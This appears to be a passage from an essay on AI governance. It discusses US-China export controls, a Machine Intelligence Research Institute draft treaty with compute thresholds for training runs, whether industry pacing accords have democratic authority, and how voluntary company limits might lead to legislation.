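Talking to a rival while holding it back can be consistent. In November Amodei praised the hotline and still wanted the United States to maintain its export controls. The controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more time to spend on safety. They also give China a reason to think that American talk of safety is meant to keep it in second place, and they encourage it to make its own chips, which Washington could not withhold.

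### What a wider agreement could offer China

The treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in November 2025 is one of the most detailed proposals for including China in an agreement. The institute is a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligent AI, possibly for decades, and would be the first two members of the council in charge.

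The draft sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Unrestricted |

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the maximum. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods and forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

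China would get an equal seat on the council and its own means of checking American compliance, and it would no longer face the risk that an American company builds superintelligence first. The draft concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead. Existing AI would remain in use, which might suit China, because it could keep using present models in its factories while the competition it is losing stopped. In return, it would have to admit inspectors and abandon any hope of overtaking the United States. The draft suggests offering other countries security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions on those that refuse.

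According to the draft, the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Its appendix describes a gradual route towards one. A smaller bargain might start with the chip rule. Washington could license foreign data centres to serve Chinese developers that kept to an agreed pace, and withdraw the licences after a breach. No source proposes this, but Washington could stop this side payment at once, whereas chips already in China are much harder to take back. The drawback is that, like any side payment in computing power, it would need close inspection.

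A council of two also looks uncomfortably like the National Front. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the council can adapt quickly, and they allow it to admit more members. But India, France or the Gulf states might see two powers dividing control of AI between them and expecting everyone else to comply. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers and called for all other countries to do without nuclear weapons. Most accepted, partly because the five promised to help with civilian nuclear energy and to work towards disarmament. India called the treaty discriminatory, never signed it, and went on to build nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would need to offer outsiders more than permission to use what the leaders already have, especially if better methods let more of them train dangerous AI.

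### Who authorised the companies

A pact that included every developer in the world would still leave out almost everyone it affected. The White House accord started as a conversation at the state dinner for Xi, where, Stan reports, Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then drafted a one-page text and sent it round before the White House lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Spain's reformers also began over private meals, but their bargains went to an elected parliament, and voters approved the constitution in 1978. Even Colombia's National Front and Chile's 1989 amendments went to a public vote. In those votes people could only choose yes or no, which may be why the votes did so little to prevent later resentment.

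Karpf argues that Amodei should not set the pace. He thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, and expects him to revise the proposals whenever they hinder Anthropic. In Karpf's view, the public should not let an industry design its own rules, even when its leaders mean well. He would start with powers the government already has, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

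Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause gives Karpf's suspicion some support. But if a private agreement to slow down lacks democratic authority, so does each company's private decision to go faster, which may be harder to undo. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would leave more time for public debate. That is a fair argument for giving the public time to decide, but it doesn't entitle the companies to decide in the public's name in the meantime.

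The public disagrees about how fast AI should advance. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a new movement, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Berkowitz reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, and that other legislators begged Johnson not to send them home before the November elections without acting. But slowing down also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and patients waiting for a treatment might vote for faster development. Companies can't weigh these claims fairly because they profit from faster development.

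An American law would give a limit much more authority than any accord among developers, but only among Americans. People in Kenya or Brazil would face the same risks without being represented in Congress. An international agreement would represent more people through their governments, though many of those governments are not elected.

### A company agreement as a bridge to law

The best argument for a company agreement is that it could take effect sooner than a law. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears could come within a year of his September essay, and Congress rarely passes complicated laws that fast. Legislators would also learn from an agreement which limits companies can keep. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

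On 30 November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026) points out in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the law Amodei wants would require 60 to 90 days. The company is therefore prepared to wait alone for between about a sixth and a quarter of the time it thinks everyone should have to wait. That is reasonable for a company whose rivals have promised no wait. Several developers could probably agree to a longer one, though perhaps not the full 60 days while Chinese developers remain outside the agreement.

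The danger is that an agreement meant to lead to legislation ends up replacing it. If the agreement seemed to work, its signatories could use it to argue against legislation, and they would know more about it than any legislator who wanted something stricter. Chile's right did not give up its appointed senators until they had stopped being useful, and AI companies may likewise keep a comfortable voluntary limit for as long as it is useful to them.

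The companies could reduce this danger by publishing the whole agreement and stating that any law on the same subject replaces it. They could also admit any developer that accepts the limit, so that newcomers don't have to undermine the agreement to be heard. The agreement should run until a law takes effect, since a known end date would weaken it. An outside body, perhaps a committee of Congress, could hold public hearings every six months, take testimony from the signatories, and recommend changes. The signatories would have to accept or reject each change publicly, so even if they rejected them all, voters would know who had refused.
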